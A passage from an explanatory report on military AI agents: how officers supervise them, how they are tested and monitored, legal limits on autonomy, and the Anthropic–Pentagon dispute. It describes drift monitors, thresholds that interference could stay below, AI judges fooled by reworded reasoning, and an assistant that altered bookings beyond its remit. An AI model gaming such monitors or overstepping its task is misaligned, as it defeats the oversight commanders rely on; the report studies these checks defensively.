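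This analogy also supports the opposing view, because a human left out the video. Commanders have always relied on staff to select and summarise evidence, and those staff make mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. An agent that left out vital evidence less often than human staff do could save lives, even if no person selected the evidence.

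Davidovic's position still has a reply. When a human staff filters evidence, a person has judged it, and an investigator can question that person and hold them responsible. Nobody can punish an agent, and its explanation of its own actions may be wrong. This reply is strong if human judgment is meant to assign responsibility or protect human dignity, but weaker if it is meant to ensure safety, which depends on whether agents or human staffs make more dangerous errors in the same work.

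How much judgment an agent takes over also depends on its design. Davidovic argues that a model would have to interpret even a coded rule about when to consult a person. That is true if the rule is part of the model's instructions, but separate software, which she recommends, can block an action until someone approves it. A headquarters could let the agent rank reports but not hide any. That would help a commander with 20 reports much more than one with 2,000, who would still read only the top of the list.

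Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She instead urges governments to rely less on a final human sign-off and to develop better testing and other safeguards. Her argument is most convincing where the agent controls the evidence and the officer cannot check it independently.

### Improving supervision

Some remedies measure how well people supervise, and others reduce how much they have to check. Recording how often operators reject an agent's recommendations, and why, is the easiest remedy, and Richard and colleagues recommend it. If 15 of 20 rejections concern exhausted crews, for example, developers know that the agent needs better information about rest.

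But a record of rejections doesn't include the errors that officers approved, so Agent A and Agent B would both have a rejection rate of 2%. To tell them apart, a second officer could re-examine 100 approved recommendations from each agent without time pressure, and should find no errors from Agent A and about eight from Agent B. The second officer should also check some rejections, since people sometimes reject good advice.

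Planting known errors among an agent's recommendations directly measures how many of them a supervisor misses. If a headquarters plants 20 wrong recommendations and the officer catches 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. If the officer also rejected six real errors, there were probably about ten real errors in total, of which about four got through. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which may be untrue of the kinds of mistakes nobody thought to plant.

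Deliberately planted errors might also keep supervisors alert, but the evidence is weak. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The two groups had 12 and six people, and participants did no better overall on later tasks after a visible failure. If the effect is real, it fades quickly, so a headquarters would have to plant errors often.

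Quick feedback may be more useful. Participants caught 28% of hidden errors in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. Practice could explain some of this gain. Planted errors also take time to check, and six an hour at two minutes each would take 12 minutes. Separate software would also have to stop any planted order that an officer approved from reaching a unit.

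Slowing the agent gives the officer more time for each decision. A limit of 30 recommendations an hour would allow two minutes for each, but if the agent still had 120 changes to propose, 90 would have to wait. Someone would have to decide which came first. If the agent decided, it would again control what the officer saw.

A headquarters could spend longer checking only the changes that are hard to reverse. If 20 of the 120 were hard to reverse, checking them would take 40 minutes, leaving 12 seconds for each of the others. It would be more honest to let those 100 proceed without individual approval, within fixed limits. Extra time also doesn't guarantee careful checking. The programmers chose how long to spend on each task and still missed most of the hidden errors.

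Approving plans rather than individual actions could reduce supervisors' workload most. Checking 40 reassignments one by one takes 80 minutes. An officer might instead spend 20 minutes on a plan for the next six hours that specifies which units may move, which must stay in reserve and how much fuel each must keep. The agent could then make changes within those limits without asking. The officer would also see how the parts of the plan fit together, which is difficult when proposals arrive one at a time.

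Dhanorkar and colleagues observed people approving a plan and then assuming that the agent had followed it. This shortcut is dangerous, so separate software should compare every order with the approved limits and stop any that break them. The limits must be specific enough to check, but a plan with too much detail soon goes out of date. If the plan names the engineer company that will build the crossing, the officer must approve a new plan as soon as that company's equipment fails. If it instead requires any fully equipped engineer company to be at the river by dawn, the agent can send another, and the software can check that it did.

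## How agents are tested and approved for use

Supervisors catch only some of an agent's mistakes, so armed forces also need to learn what mistakes it makes before relying on it. Richard and colleagues divide this work into testing, evaluation and deciding whether to field the agent. Testers collect data on how the agent behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge the data against stated criteria. A senior authority, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. A navy might therefore field an agent for its ships despite mediocre test results because it is short of watch officers, or reject one that tested well because it is too expensive.

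### The assurance case

An assurance case gives that authority a reason to trust the test results. It consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that links the two. For the ship agent, the claim might be that it correctly identifies at least 95% of merchant ships in peacetime. The evidence might be a spring trial near one port, in which the agent identified 970 of 1,000 ships. The argument would be that the trial is a good guide to later work because, for example, the sensors, traffic and software will be the same.

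If the navy then sends the agent to a busier strait, with three months of new entries in its memory, the claim and the evidence stay the same, but the argument linking them no longer holds. Richard and colleagues consider this link the weak point for agents. Programme staff could complete every required test and still know little about how their agent will behave in service.

Auditors may also disagree about whether an assurance case is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) identifies a lack of objective criteria for accepting one. Auditors need expertise in both safety and data science. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, proposes organising all the evidence under explicit claims and updating the case for as long as the system operates.

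### American guidance

According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are unpredictable and can change with small changes in input, and developers revise the components often, so testers struggle to generalise from any one result. The guidebook advises test teams to join projects early, to use mathematical proof alongside trials and to treat testing as a continuing "campaign of learning". Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, likewise urge the department to stop thinking of testing as a single event.

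This guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI, the technology behind today's agents, to later releases. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. Guidebooks are advice. On an undated web page, the department's developmental test office describes formally approved policy on testing AI as "not yet available".

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) publishes frameworks for planning tests. They cover the AI model, its integration with other systems, the people who work with it and its performance in operations, which roughly matches the distinction between model, agent and deployed system. The office's checklist also includes a question for programme staff about whether they have set clear indicators for retiring a system.

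Programmes may not use CDAO's supplementary guidance on testing AI unless they look for it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through a hypothetical targeting programme under the department's pathway for buying software. The pathway requires a test strategy, but the AI-specific content, such as suitable metrics and a description of the conditions in which the system should work, comes from the CDAO guidance. A programme that followed only the pathway's core rules might therefore satisfy them with a test strategy that barely dealt with AI.

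ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that in early 2026 the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also asked companies for an evaluation harness, software that connects to AI models and runs tests on them. The harness had to support agent testing and simulated attacks, and monitor models continuously.

Cyber agencies have published the newest official advice written specifically for agents, including the Australian notice of July 2026 recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published guidance on secure adoption of agentic artificial intelligence systems* (2026). This advice is mainly about security, so it helps a headquarters decide what an agent may access but not whether the agent's plans are good enough.

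### British rules

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a compulsory directive covering all defence projects that include AI. Project teams must define the conditions in which the AI has performed acceptably, which the ministry calls its operational design domain. They must show that the AI works throughout those conditions, including at the edges, and behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside them. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones, because improving one behaviour can damage another. Once the system is in service, staff must monitor its surroundings and performance.

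The ministry also recognises that testers sometimes cannot gather convincing evidence, for instance because requirements are vague or the AI adapts. If this "assurance risk" is too high, teams must not adopt AI. In other cases, they may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than whatever it replaces. For example, an agent that plans vehicle routes should fail no more often than human planners. This standard is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how often human planners fail, which a headquarters may never have measured.

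These rules do not fully fit agents. The ministry expects teams to plan for AI that changes during use, but its rule on retesting applies when someone updates the AI, and an agent can change by storing a memory without anyone deciding to update it. Performance monitoring, which is compulsory, could reveal such a change if staff chose the right measures. But the team might be unable to find the cause, because contracts only "should consider" long-term access to the supplier's data, algorithms and models.

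The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that practice lagged behind the directive. From 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, they describe AI assurance in defence as "nascent" and short of technical staff and secure computing. Intelligence and security agencies were further ahead and did most of their assurance work themselves. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, built Bailo, a tool that puts each model's record through a technical review and a policy review.

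Attitudes may be as big an obstacle as skills. One interviewee said that people in defence saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than delivery. The ministry has named Responsible AI Senior Officers to help its organisations apply the directive. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 paper by Cockburn and Farrow, who identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence, and called for better methods and guidance.

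Faster purchasing could strain this limited capacity further. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that since April 2026 the ministry has sent AI and other software through a three-month fast lane. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award.

### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues asked whether established test methods can support the promises that officials make about agents. They screened 26 documents from American, British and NATO bodies and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each practice relies on, and compared those assumptions with the seven properties of agents. They found eight assumptions, and agents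 weaken all of them.

| Assumption | What testers normally take for granted | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible behaviour into groups and test a sample from each | Agents compose new sequences of actions, and similar requests can lead to very different ones |
| Known inputs | They can list what the system will receive | Agents choose their own sources, so a change in test conditions also changes the inputs |
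| Fixed connections | The system works with the same tools and databases as during certification | New tools and subagents can join after approval |
| Repeatability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Early differences carry through a run, and memory can link one run to the next |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change an agent's behaviour under the same version number |
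| Stable objective | The goal stays as it was when they designed the test | Agents reorder their subgoals, and useful adaptation can look like goal drift |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents write their messages to one another during the task, so nobody can specify them in advance |
| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | Speed, delegation and changing behaviour make the operator's job harder |

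The study includes no experiments and covers only public documents. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers may have informal methods that aren't in any manual. The researchers interviewed about a dozen people in July and August 2026 to help interpret the documents, but found the interviewees through personal relationships, so the group may not represent the profession.

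### Two reassignments that look the same

The agent that reassigns military units illustrates the first assumption. A division with 30 units and 40 tasks has 1,200 ways to give one unit one task, and 1.44 million sequences of two such orders. Testers cannot try them all, so they usually use equivalence partitioning, which means dividing the possibilities into groups that should each produce the same kind of behaviour and testing one or two from each group.

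In the example from Richard and colleagues, the agent proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit guarding the force that will make the most important attack, an hour before that force moves. Both reassign one unit, so the test plan groups them together. Testers who sample only the maintenance change would pass the agent without learning that it might leave the attacking force unguarded.

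They could prevent this mistake by grouping units by whom each one protects and how soon the protected force will act, but they would have to think of every such distinction beforehand. Conventional planning software could expose the same flaw in a test plan. The problem is worse with agents because they create combinations that nobody listed, and their tools may allow actions that no commander explicitly authorised.

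Richard and colleagues conclude that current evidence cannot support a broad claim that an agent is fit for command and control, and propose ten narrower claims instead. The most promising are that the agent works within a bounded mission, that its full sequence of actions is acceptable, that separate software enforces critical rules, and that testers know how much its behaviour varies.

### A bounded mission

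A navy could approve the ship agent only for reporting merchant traffic in one stretch of sea, in peacetime, with at least two working sensors. Developers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle, then test it in scenarios from across that range.

Declaring the conditions also lets testers measure how much of the mission their tests cover. If the navy allows for five combinations of working sensors, four levels of traffic, three sea states, and day or night, there are 120 sets of conditions (5 × 4 × 3 × 2). Twenty well-chosen sets include every possible pair of conditions, such as heavy traffic at night. Testers could run each of the 20 many times instead of running all 120 once or twice.

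The tests might still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as heavy traffic, rough seas and a missing radar. The method relies on most faults needing only a few conditions to occur, and Richard and colleagues note that nobody has shown this to be true of agents.

War is also harder to describe in advance than a road network, and an opponent has reason to push the agent outside its approved conditions. Jamming may weaken a sensor gradually, for example, so someone has to decide when the sensor no longer counts as working.

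### Correctness over the whole trajectory

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, as the assistant that altered an Australian gym's bookings did. To judge the agent's steps, testers need a standard of correct behaviour, which software engineers call a test oracle. They can write some standards as rules about the order of events, such as "check the airspace before launching the drone". A program can check every run against that rule, however the agent words its reasoning. Testers can also score whether the agent chose the right tool and gave it the right information. When no correct answer exists, they can run the agent with and without a new skill and examine where its steps differ.

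These methods work best for finding specific mistakes. Testers need a reliable record of launches to check a rule about them, and experts need a lot of time to label individual steps. Comparing two runs shows how they differ, but may not show which was better. Officers can also reasonably disagree about whether a step in a campaign plan was wise, so testers have no complete standard for open-ended planning.

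### AI models as judges

Testers can save time by having another language model read the record of each agent run and score it against written criteria. Some of these models also gather evidence, for example by inspecting the files the agent produced. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such models were almost as reliable as humans on software tasks.

Later studies found AI judges less reliable. No judge did well on every type of task in the first set of agent trajectories that experts had labelled to test such judges. A second study found that rewording the criteria without changing their meaning could change a judge's verdict. In a third, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. An agent could therefore get a different score because it described its work differently, and an attacker who influenced that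 description could exploit this.

Even a fairly accurate AI judge may be unsuitable for certification. Suppose ten of 1,000 runs are unsafe, and a judge catches 90% of the unsafe runs but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag about 59 runs, only nine of them unsafe. Staff could check those 59 much faster than all 1,000, so the judge would be useful for sorting, but it would pass one of the ten unsafe runs. Richard and colleagues recommend using AI judges to explore results and decide what people should examine, and validating each judge before relying on it. The same caution applies to the Princeton safety scores and the explanation for the sepsis teams' failures, since both relied on a language model's labels.

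### Rules enforced before an action takes effect

Testers can make a stronger claim about separate software that checks an agent's proposed actions, because they only have to show that it blocks every action that breaks a rule, without predicting what the agent will propose. For the reassignment agent, a rule requiring an officer's approval to move any screening unit within six hours of an attack would have stopped the dangerous proposal.

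*Policy Cards* (2025) offers a format for writing such rules so that software can read them. Its defence example is an assistant that plans drone missions for a coalition. The rules prohibit the assistant from using force on its own and require it to refer target designation to a person. They also require a check for conflicts with friendly forces and a permanent record of any override. The example shows that the format can express military rules, but it doesn't test whether those rules prevent harm.

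Some designs split the checking into two stages. Before deployment, engineers prove mathematically that the rules have a desired property, for example that no permitted sequence of orders can leave an attacking force unguarded. During operations, the software only has to compare each action with the rules, which is much quicker. Other designs require the agent to satisfy a rule with a stated probability, such as on 99% of runs. That might be enough for a rule about the layout of a report, but a commander would probably want the software to block every action that breaks a rule on the use of force.

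The checker can still fail if its information is wrong. For example, it would let the dangerous order through if the database didn't list the unit as a screening force. Vague orders such as "keep up the pressure on the enemy" are also hard to turn into rules.

### Measured variation between runs

Testers measure how much an agent's behaviour varies by running it repeatedly on the same task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. The spread of results becomes a baseline. If the agent later behaves well outside this baseline, something has probably changed. Testers need a separate baseline for each kind of task, because a steady overall success rate can hide erratic behaviour on one kind.

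They can compare the steps an agent takes as well as its success rate. Richard and colleagues describe MI9, a monitoring framework that measures changes in tool use with a statistic called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is a tool's share of use during testing, q is its share in service and m is the average of the two. The sums run over all the tools. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the agent has switched to entirely different tools.

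During testing, the ship agent might begin with radar on 70% of requests, transponder reports on 20% and aircraft sightings on 10%. In service, the shares might be 40%, 50% and 10%, which gives a D of about 0.08. Whether this change is worrying depends on the baseline. It would deserve an investigation if D never exceeded 0.02 between groups of test runs.

The navy cannot tell from the statistic whether the change was a mistake. The agent may have turned to transponder reports because of a false entry in its memory, or because the radar was broken and the reports were the best source left.

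### The other six claims

Testers have candidate methods for all six remaining claims, including finding the reason for a change, but most of these methods are less mature.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: testers can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified | Replays of recorded runs, and tests that alter one part of the memory | A replay covers only the interactions that the software recorded |
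| Correction: a corrected fact reaches every decision that depends on it in time | Tests that correct a fact and follow the effects through later plans and other agents | Agents may act on the old fact before the correction arrives |
| Composition: testers can explain any difference between a team and its members | The same scenarios with different team structures | The number of possible teams quickly becomes too large to test |
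| Interfaces: testers can observe and characterise what agents pass to one another | Altered messages, and measurements of how the receiving agent responds | Ordinary language allows far more variations than testers can try |
| Attribution and propagation: testers can find where a failure began and how it spread | Known faults planted where one agent hands work to another | Checks catch malformed messages more easily than plausible false ones |
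| Emergence: testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in a team | Monitoring of consistency, tool use and coordination | Nobody has validated the thresholds for raising an alarm |

Many of these methods come from preprints, and none has been validated in command and control. The ten claims also leave out supervision, so a programme could support all ten and still lack evidence that its officers can catch the agent's mistakes. That evidence requires experiments with people, which were outside the study's scope. Researchers would also need to measure the agent's baseline performance before they could judge whether operators trusted it too much or too little.

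### Evidence that expires

Because an agent can change in service, Richard and colleagues argue that approval should be a continuing decision. Evidence would expire after a limited time or a specified event, and someone would have to renew it.

Much of the new evidence would come from monitoring. A monitor that continually updates its baseline for normal behaviour is good at detecting sudden changes but can miss slow ones. Suppose the ship agent consults aircraft reports on 30% of requests, and that share falls by two percentage points a month. A monitor that compares each month with the previous one, and raises an alarm at a five-point change, would raise none even after ten months, when the share had fallen to 10%. With the same threshold, a monitor that compared each month with the original 30% would raise an alarm in the third month. A navy could use both monitors, but it should keep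 the thresholds secret, because opponents who knew them could keep their interference just below them.

As another fixed reference, the navy would keep a frozen copy of the agent exactly as testers approved it, with the same model, settings and starting memory. It would periodically give the copy and the agent in service the same sample of real requests and compare their behaviour. Both would need to run each request several times, because their behaviour could differ by chance.

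A lasting difference between the two versions would suggest that accumulated memory had changed the agent's behaviour. This could be an improvement, because the agent in service may have learned which radar is unreliable. The comparison would also miss any fault that both versions share. If the copy asked for information that the original agent had never requested, a recording of the original task would not contain it.

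Some events should trigger new tests straight away. For the ship agent, these might include a new model, a new tool, a move to different waters or behaviour outside the agreed baseline. When a new agent joins a team, testers should reassess the whole team. The hardest question is how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests, which Richard and colleagues leave for future research. Testing will never stop if the threshold is too low, but commanders will rely on outdated results if it is too high.

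In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can submit a plan to the regulator that describes future changes, how it will test them and how they might affect patients. Once the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval for each one. A navy could similarly let the ship agent store new sightings and receive updated charts, but require new approval before giving it the power to redirect aircraft.

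The comparison is limited because a device manufacturer chooses when to make a change, while an agent's memory changes as it works. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes a related tool that produces a new, dated assurance record whenever engineers patch defence software. These records would give certifiers a useful history of declared changes but miss any that occurred between patches. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest that a change in behaviour should itself be grounds for reopening approval, an idea they draw from aviation and nuclear power.

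Some uncertainty will remain even with good monitoring. Richard and colleagues want each uncertainty that remains to have a named owner and an expiry condition. If nobody has tested the ship agent against a new type of jammer, for example, the fleet's operations chief could accept that risk in writing until 1 March. After that date, the agent would lose permission to work in jammed waters unless someone had tested it or the chief had renewed the decision. This would prevent a temporary exception from becoming permanent through neglect, though it would not make the agent safer against the jammer.

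### The case for fielding early

Many officials are more concerned that approval takes too long. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May 2026 that traditional programmes too often delivered systems that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. He wants engineers to work alongside users and refine systems in live environments. His office has cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days.

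Project Maven's engineers first assumed that analysts needed software to find objects in drone video. By working with the analysts, they found that better image recognition was not enough, because the analysts were switching between eight disconnected screens. A laboratory test of the image software would not have revealed this.

Delay can also make test results irrelevant. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports Stanley's estimate that software can take up to two years to receive an authority to operate, the formal permission to run on the department's networks. METR recently found that the length of task models can finish was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years. The department is testing AI agents that could do some of the compliance work. This might save time without reducing behavioural testing,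 if people check the documents the agents write.

User feedback is much better at exposing obvious problems than hidden ones. An analyst will complain about an awkward interface but may never learn that an agent left out an important report. In the programming experiment, participants missed most of the hidden errors even though they could run the code. Users are also unlikely to encounter a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks until many of them rely on the system. If that failure sends a unit to the wrong place during a battle, people may die before anyone discovers the problem.

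The two approaches are compatible if early use cannot do much damage. A division could first run the reassignment agent alongside its staff, without sending any of the agent's orders. Officers would compare the agent's proposals with their own and record what happened. The division could then let the agent reassign maintenance units within fixed limits, and extend its authority to combat units only after gathering separate evidence for that work. Richard and colleagues recommend this kind of staged fielding.

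Public evidence doesn't yet show whether early fielding has made military agents more reliable. Stanley's statement gives figures for users, speed and deployed agents, but no error rates or test results. Agent Network's launch announcement included no test results either, and the American guidebooks and the British directive contain no independent test report or audit of an agent in service. Such reports may exist in classified form. Even a published summary of the number of trials, the conditions and the types of failure would let outsiders judge whether users are finding the most important errors and reporting them in their feedback.

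## Who decides how much autonomy is allowed

Even when an agent tests well, legislatures can limit by law what it may do without asking, defence ministries can issue rules, and commanders can impose tighter restrictions in their own operations. The companies that supply the models can also attach conditions to their use. Most formal rules on military autonomy deal with weapons, so they only partly cover agents that plan, analyse or recommend. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War fought publicly over the conditions Anthropic had attached to its models, and the courts have not finished deciding the dispute.

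### American rules

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The American government told UN negotiators in 2018 that the right level can differ between weapons and situations, and that people need not control a weapon manually but should decide how, when, where and why to use it. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve every attack, although people often describe it that way.

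Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

An agent that only recommends targets can avoid this review. Suppose an agent ranks ten vehicles as possible targets, an officer picks one, and a missile attacks it. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target. This would be true even if the ranking software were part of the missile system, because the directive lets semi-autonomous systems find and prioritise targets for an operator. If the software belongs to a separate planning tool, it may not count as part of a weapon. Either way, the officer's choice meets the definition, even if the agent left out evidence that would have changed the officer's mind.

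The boundary is harder to draw when an agent gives orders to machines. Davidovic cites a $100 million prize that the Defense Innovation Unit announced in January 2026 for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into tasks for autonomous vehicles. If a commander told such software to "stop the convoy" and it sent an armed drone after the lead truck, officials would have to decide whether the commander or the software had selected the target. The White House's 2026 order to review the directive gave the department a chance to answer such questions.

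The department's AI strategy, dated 9 January 2026, encourages wider use of agents. Davidovic quotes its plan to develop them for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy also requires an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. Under that clause, the law and the department's own rules limit what an agent may do, and the supplier cannot add further limits.

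According to Stanley, the commands that will use the agents help run some of the strategy's projects, including Agent Network. This puts people who know the work in charge of the design, but it also gives the users who most want fast agents a say over how much authority those agents have.

The Biden administration had issued a more restrictive framework for national security AI in 2024. It banned some uses, including removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required extra safeguards for uses classed as high-impact. But it was presidential policy, so a later president could replace it without Congress's approval.

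Congress can make a limit more durable by writing it into law, but it has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the defence department to tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for 2026 created a steering committee to study the most advanced AI and how the department should govern it. Neither provision specifies what an agent may do.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the change follows a September executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. The change affects only names, since the new term covers the same technologies and the office's programmes continue.

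### British, allied and international rules

Outside the United States, too, the rules differ in whether anyone has to obey them.

| Rule | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding on states | Attacks, whatever software helped to plan them |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Compulsory within the Ministry of Defence | All defence projects that include AI |
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | Political commitment | Allies' military AI |
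| Declarations from the REAIM summits | Political commitment by the states that endorse them | Military AI in general |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty in force | Weapons that select and attack targets |

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether a person or an agent found the target. Commanders must still distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to spare civilians. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of any new "means or method of warfare". Lawyers can disagree about whether a planning agent counts as one, because its advice harms nobody until someone acts on it.

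A British policy published in 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like "appropriate" in the American directive, the phrase leaves the amount of involvement open to case-by-case decisions. JSP 936 also applies to agents that are not used with weapons, but it mainly concerns testing and assurance.

NATO's six principles, like the American principles of 2020, include reliability and governability, and each ally decides how to apply them. REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, produces declarations that no court can enforce. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, fewer than half of the countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

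The UN talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons and work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Davidovic points out that these talks and REAIM call for human judgment before or when forces deploy a weapon. An agent that sorts the intelligence may already have shaped the decision by then, so the international proposals have much the same gap as the American directive.

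### Anthropic's limits and the department's objection

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the Anthropic dispute. It draws on emails, official letters and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

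The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. This was the company's main argument about weapons. In an email of 15 January, he said the limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The company also said giving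 up the limits would contradict its values.

The reliability argument fits the evidence that agents are inconsistent and that testers cannot easily rule out rare failures. A developer may also know of weaknesses that a customer has not found. But the department can reply that it has its own process for testing autonomous weapons, and the argument supports a ban only until tests show that a model is good enough. The argument from values could justify a permanent ban, so a military customer needs to know which argument a supplier is relying on before it can judge how long a restriction will last.

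The department held that the government decides which lawful uses to make of the tools it buys. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that no vendor would "hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be useless against an attack that leaves only minutes to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

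The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The two sides still disagreed about whether a company could sell the department a model while ruling out some lawful uses of it.

The distrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that press reports Anthropic gave the court linked the incident to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no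 objection to the use.

### The designation and the court cases

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats conflict, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

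Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and the department soon gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here".

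Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | District court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
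| Decision | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Main reason | The department punished Anthropic for public criticism and had no sound basis to fear sabotage | The law does not require a bad motive, and the department had enough evidence of risk |
| Position in late 2026 | Blocked, but open to appeal | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The results can coexist because the laws define risk differently. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. It held that risk under the 2018 act depends on what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive, so even well-meant restrictions can count as a risk.

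The courts disagreed about the department's motive. Lin concluded that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. She relied partly on Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. The court left the choice between competing risks to the president and the secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

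Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the act's other terms, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts. On her reading, a company that openly states its restrictions and enforces them is not a supply-chain risk. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

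On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

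Until a court decides otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies can use it. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that firms consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

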